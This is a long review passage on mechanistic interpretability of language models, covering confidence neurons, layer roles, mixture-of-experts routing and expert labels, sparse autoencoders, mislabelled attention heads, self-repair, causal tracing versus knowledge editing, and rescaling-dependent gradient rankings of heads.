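In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average, both with the normalization scale free to change and with it held fixed. For random neurons in GPT-2 small, the loss changed by about the same amount in both cases. For six suspected confidence neurons, it changed much less with the scale fixed. These neurons write almost entirely along the unembedding's smallest singular directions, which barely affect the scores. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

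*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three confidence neurons from GPT-2 medium lowered the entropy of its predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, removing them changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

An analyst can look for such neurons in a new checkpoint by searching the last MLP for output vectors that have large norms but lie mostly in those smallest directions. The same pattern in an earlier layer is harder to interpret, because later layers may use directions that have little direct effect on the logits. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium that makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the first token, which effectively switches the head off.

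### What changes with depth

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how many neurons recur across training runs. They correlated neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five existing copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had counterparts in the other copies, with correlations at least 0.5 above a random baseline, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) finds that more than 80% of such neurons persist from one training checkpoint to the next. These neurons usually have clear roles, but they are too few for an analyst to label most of a new model by analogy.

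**Early layers** mostly respond to surface features of the text. The recurring neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 medium often detect one word or word piece, and others in layers 0–2 respond to a token's position. Neurons that detect the previous token are most common in layers 4–6. In Geva and colleagues' model, shallow patterns, such as inputs ending in the same word, dominated layers 1–9, and removing the last word changed responses more in these layers than in later ones.

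**Middle layers** contain more neurons for topics and contexts. They also contain most of the conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that these neurons add related concepts, such as "Dublin" when the residual stream contains "Ireland", but have not yet tested this by ablation.

**Late layers** shape the prediction. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after the halfway point, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

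Lad and colleagues, who also did the layer-swapping experiments, divide the network into four similar stages, which *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) lists as detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. The boundaries differ between models, and some signs from older designs don't apply to newer ones. For example, neurons whose output opposes their input are mostly in the early layers in GPT-2, but mostly in the later layers in gated models.

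### What router weights show about experts

A router scores each expert by taking the dot product of the token's vector with that expert's row of weights, so the row is an input direction for the whole expert. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that during training, each token routed to an expert changes the expert's router row and its neurons' input weights along the same direction. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B, higher router scores went with stronger responses inside the selected expert. If a checkpoint no longer shows which router row belongs to which expert, this relationship might help to match them.

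Similar router rows don't necessarily mean similar experts. As *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, adding the same vector to every row makes the rows more alike without changing which experts a softmax router selects. Training can have a comparable effect. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how they balanced the load across experts. The average cosine between rows was 0.57–0.63 with the usual extra loss term and 0.13–0.32 without it. Subtracting the average row from each row before comparing them removes the shared part.

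Routing statistics can mislead too. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the most-used experts for nine subject areas in three models and found an average overlap of about 0.87 (shared experts divided by all experts in either set). For models that select eight experts, this means two subjects share seven or eight of them on average. But they normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and exam questions in the same format tend to end alike, so part of the overlap may come from the format. Context also affects routing more in later layers. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the word "apple" was routed to many of the same experts in everyday text as in code in the first layer, but that fewer were shared in later layers.

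### How often an expert has a describable specialty

The role found for a component depends heavily on the test. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used a language model to describe each expert from the 20 passages where it contributed most to the residual stream. A second language model then used the description to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. They were more often labeled with narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, than with broad subjects.

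*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a harder test. Any passage with a token routed to the expert could be a positive example, and only 15% of the examples were positive. On this test, Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, while RouterInterp scored 0.60 and 0.49. Answering "active" every time would score 0.67 on the first test and 0.26 on this one. Most experts therefore seem to have a strongest use that can be described, but a short description of it misses many of their other uses.

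RouterInterp's descriptions often list unrelated uses for the same expert. For example, one expert handles both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. Each expert's features fell into about 11 of these groups on average, compared with one group for an expert with a single specialty and about 17 if features were assigned at random.

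Herbst and colleagues also wrote prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, it went unselected 80% of the time. This is weak evidence of a specialty, because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so the average expert would go unselected about 87.5% of the time.

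Experts were easier to describe in models that select a smaller share of them. Grok-2 selects two of eight experts, like Mixtral, the least selective model in Herbst and colleagues' comparison. Each of Grok-2's experts therefore probably does many different things. At the other extreme, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses a special design with very small experts, but only 15% of them are clear single-topic specialists.

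### Neurons with several meanings

The main limit on all these labels is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Geva and colleagues' annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, looking only at the strongest responses. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons.

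A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small network trained on a model's activations to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps only the largest values. A description can then list a neuron's or expert's features separately instead of summarizing them under one theme. In Lasy and colleagues' test on gpt-oss-20b, grouping the examples by feature raised the score from 0.42 to about 0.49.

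A new model has no such dictionary. Training one requires a working reconstruction of the model. Lasy and colleagues used 100 million tokens to train dictionaries of 32,768 features for four layers of OLMoE. If the checkpoint has a known parent, the parent's dictionary may be worth trying, provided it still reconstructs the new model's activations well.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split neurons without a dictionary. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a vector $v$ close to a neuron's weight vector $w$ whose token scores have high kurtosis, by minimizing

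$$-\lambda\log\bigl(1+\operatorname{Kurt}(vU^\top)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w,v)$$

It then masks the tokens that stand out and repeats the search, 50 times per vector in the main experiments. The search needs only the weights, but a wrong unembedding would ruin the results. Glitch tokens have to be masked from the start.

To test the results, a language model wrote sentences that matched each component's description and others that did not. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 46–71% of ROTATE's components, compared with 33–49% for features from existing dictionaries and 17–25% for random components. The descriptions drew on example texts as well as token lists, so this was not a test of weights alone. ROTATE's advantage was smaller in Gemma's layer 4 than in Llama's layer 18, as expected from a method that reads weights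 through the unembedding.

An analyst may not need to train a dictionary at first. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends learning as much as possible from individual neurons before training a dictionary. The latter paper also acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

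## What goes wrong when a component is mislabelled

If a program assigns normalization tensors to the wrong places, as the Grok-2 port did at first, the mistake will normally show up in the loss. A wrong label for a head or neuron has no effect on the loss, because the network never uses the label. It does harm when someone relies on it to decide which heads to prune, which layer to edit or which activations to monitor.

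### A label based on one kind of text

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small got its first label from tests on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and Mary gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that several "name mover" heads raise the score for "John" while head 10.7 lowers it, so they called it a negative name mover. Other researchers found heads that lower the score of the expected token in repeated sequences and called them anti-induction heads. Both labels suggest that such heads counteract the rest of the model.

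McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general function. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This copy suppression lowers the model's average loss. The head looks faulty on the name prompts only because the right answer there is a word that has already appeared.

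To test the new label, they removed everything else that the head does. They kept its attention only to tokens that the model already predicted strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the reduced version. $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence after replacing the head's direct effect with its average. The result was 76.9%, so about a quarter of the head's effect remains unexplained.

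An analyst who believed the older label might prune the head to improve the model's handling of names. This would help on prompts like those used to find the head, but make predictions worse on ordinary text. Testing the head on other text would reveal the mistake. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of web-text predictions where the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample showed copy suppression.

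Neurons can mislead in the same way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly often share a clear theme, but the theme changes with the dataset. It recommends running such experiments on several datasets.

### Crediting the wrong heads with learning from examples

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond copying repeated sequences. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in the prompt.

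*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

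In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function vector score, and in seven models they didn't overlap. But function vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. This correlation had made the old label seem more accurate than it was. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, even when the researchers spared the top induction heads.

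Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters when researchers used the older measure, the difference in loss between two positions. The two lines of research therefore reached different conclusions partly because they used the same name for two different abilities.

Some later results still favour induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced two small models to chance on synthetic token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because the task depends on patterns that recur in the sequence, which induction heads are known to exploit. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) found that removing the top induction heads hurt few-shot tasks more than removing random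 heads, but that comparison alone can't rule out the overlap Yin and Steinhardt found.

A random-head control was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Removing each type of head while sparing the other, and measuring both abilities, caught this mistake. Testing other components also helps. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the strongest induction head from Pythia-70M lowered a copying score by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The head's effect is therefore not evidence that attention has a special role, though the head may still matter, since an MLP layer is much larger than one head.

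Someone going by attention patterns could also have mistaken some function vector heads for induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that these heads attend like induction heads on few-shot prompts but not on random repeated tokens.

The newer label has limits too. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one test, they added each type of vector for the concept "opposite" to Llama 3.1 70B after the word "salty". The vector from open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

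In all four models tested, the five heads that represented a concept most similarly across formats included none of the top five function vector heads. An analyst should therefore not assume that a head labelled "represents opposites" causes the model to produce them, or that a head that causes the model to produce opposites represents them.

### Heads whose removal changes little

On the name prompts, GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one by 2.57 logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate for their loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An analyst who removed only the main heads might wrongly conclude that they account for about a tenth of the behaviour.

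Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it for whole attention layers and asked which component should count as responsible, the one that acts in the intact model or the one that takes over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

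Self-repair is the change in the correct token's score when the head's output is replaced with its output on unrelated text, minus the change in the head's own direct contribution to that score. If the contribution falls by 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes even raised the correct token's score. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from the final normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so the normalization enlarges the contributions of the remaining components. Copy suppression contributes too, because head 10.7 has less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting the name. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of self-repair on the name prompts to head 10.7 and one similar head.

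Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components don't switch on in response to damage. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers set these neurons to intermediate values as well as removing their signal entirely. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal value, $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of a statement, and $\lambda = -1$ is the value for the opposite version. The contribution of a later component was roughly

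$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose $\gamma$ is −0.5 contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.5 when $\lambda = 0$. It would look like a dormant backup even though it responds to the main neuron by the same rule in both cases.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On the GPT-2 name prompts, seven of ten heads fit the formula. The evidence covers only those prompts and one true-or-false task, so other kinds of self-repair may work differently. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports a gradual response in Pythia-410M, where the backup response grew and copy suppression faded as ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time.

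The same experiment shows why a label read from weights can be wrong. One neuron in Llama 3 8B strongly suppresses "lie", "lies" and "lying". Its weights suggest a role in judging truth, but in the intact model it slightly opposes the right answer. It supports the right answer only after a large enough disturbance to the main neuron.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the known heads $S$ and then test every other head $u$ again:

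$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_u)$$

Here $z$ is the model's logits after removing the heads in the subscript, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change. Removing a backup head has a small effect while the main heads are in place and a larger one after they are gone. A randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing random sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the main heads, lowered the figure to about 40%. The method therefore needs a correct list of main heads to start from.

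Another check is to test a component both by removing it and by restoring it. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes little, but restoring one head's normal output in a run with a corrupted prompt can still bring the answer back. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns, however, that changing activations along a chosen direction can suggest a role that the direction does not normally have. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds that the earlier paper's definition of an illusion would also rule out reasonable explanations.

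### Knowing where a fact is without knowing where to edit it

Causal tracing looks for the layers that carry a fact. In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after a sentence about the location of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

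$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

The editing method ROME changes an MLP layer that was chosen using averaged tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the reasoning behind that choice on 652 facts. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 worked very well on average, even though tracing often placed the fact elsewhere. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing or strengthening facts.

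Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. A layer may therefore be correctly labelled as carrying a fact without being the best place to edit that fact.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) reports how much less accurate edits are when they rely on tracing. The table shows the accuracy of edits on the paper's WikiBio dataset.

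| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer for all facts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The layers in the last two rows were chosen using the test results, so those figures are somewhat optimistic. A layer chosen on a separate set of facts usually worked well too, so trying edits on a small sample of facts is a practical alternative to tracing.

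The sample should include rephrased prompts. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), edits to higher layers worked on the original prompt but less well on rephrasings. Rephrasing can also expose an unreliable tracing result. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording.

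A second tracing method might not have caught the mistake. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used three methods to locate facts in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The three methods agreed closely, and only editing the models showed that their results matched the best layers for editing in one model (correlation 0.98) but not in the other (0.33).

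Localization can still help if it identifies a stage of the calculation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They edited the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly, because the rise suggested that the model was looking up the sport there. These edits held up better under multiple-choice questions and further training than edits guided by causal tracing. Tracing tends to select later components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, so editing those components may leave the fact itself in the model.

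### Edits that work just as well at random heads

Successful edits are also weak evidence that a component has a particular role. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied the 16 attention heads, out of a model's 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads had a particular role in truthfulness.

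But the same activations had determined both the choice of heads and the direction of the edit, which may have put the random heads at a disadvantage. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning attention output matrices throughout the model, and so did many of the edits at random heads. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 single heads and found five that were enough on their own, none of which had stood out in the original search.

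A random control is fair only if the researcher also optimizes the edit for the random heads. Wang and Veitch point out that such labels don't provide a way to monitor a model either, because changes at unrelated heads can alter its truthfulness. A monitor that watched only the original 16 heads could miss such a change. This is an inference from the editing results, and Wang and Veitch don't report how often a real monitor would fail.

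### Rankings that depend on how the weights are written

Developers often rank heads by the size of their gradients, which show how quickly the loss changes as the weights change, and may then prune the lowest-ranked heads. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that this ranking can be put in any order without changing the network's function.

The proof uses the freedom to multiply a head's query weights by $c$ and divide its key weights by $c$. The attention scores stay the same, but the query gradient becomes $c$ times smaller and the key gradient $c$ times larger. If the original gradients have norms $q$ and $k$, the head's combined score is

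$$S(c) = \sqrt{\frac{q^2}{c^2} + c^2k^2}$$

Suppose head A has gradient norms of 3 and 4, for a score of 5, and head B has norms of 1 and 1, for a score of 1.41. Rescaling head B with $c = 0.1$ changes its norms to 10 and 0.1 and raises its score to 10, above head A's. Rescaling can raise a head's score without limit as long as both gradients are nonzero, so it can produce any ranking of the heads. The same rescaling works with RoPE and, for whole groups of heads, with grouped-query attention.

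Kim showed how misranking attention heads can damage an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Before pruning, the original and a rescaled copy made identical predictions. Kim then pruned the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each. The two sets of pruned heads differed in only four heads, but the original's accuracy fell to 50.92%, about chance, while the copy kept 94.84%. The unaltered checkpoint gave the worse ranking, so using the weights as published does not ensure a reliable ranking.

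This can happen even when nobody has disguised the model, because some compression programs rescale weights before a later program ranks them. In one of Kim's milder tests, rescaling the value and output weights led to an accuracy gap of 17.89 percentage points after pruning.

The check is to rescale the model, confirm that its outputs haven't changed, and rank the heads again. One of Kim's remedies is to multiply each gradient norm by the norm of its weights, which cancels the rescaling. If head B's query weights have a norm of 2 and a gradient norm of 1, the product is $2 \times 1 = 2$ before the change and $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ after it. Another is to give each pair of matrices equal norms before calculating gradients. Both produced consistent rankings in Kim's tests of simple rescaling. More general changes of coordinates require a different score, which doesn't rank individual coordinates.

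A consistent ranking can still be wrong. After balancing the norms, Kim got the same list of heads from both versions of each model, but pruning those heads could still reduce accuracy. Kim recommends ranking heads by the effect of removing them, which doesn't depend on how the weights are written. That method can still underrate a head if backup heads take over when it is removed, as happens with GPT-2's name movers.
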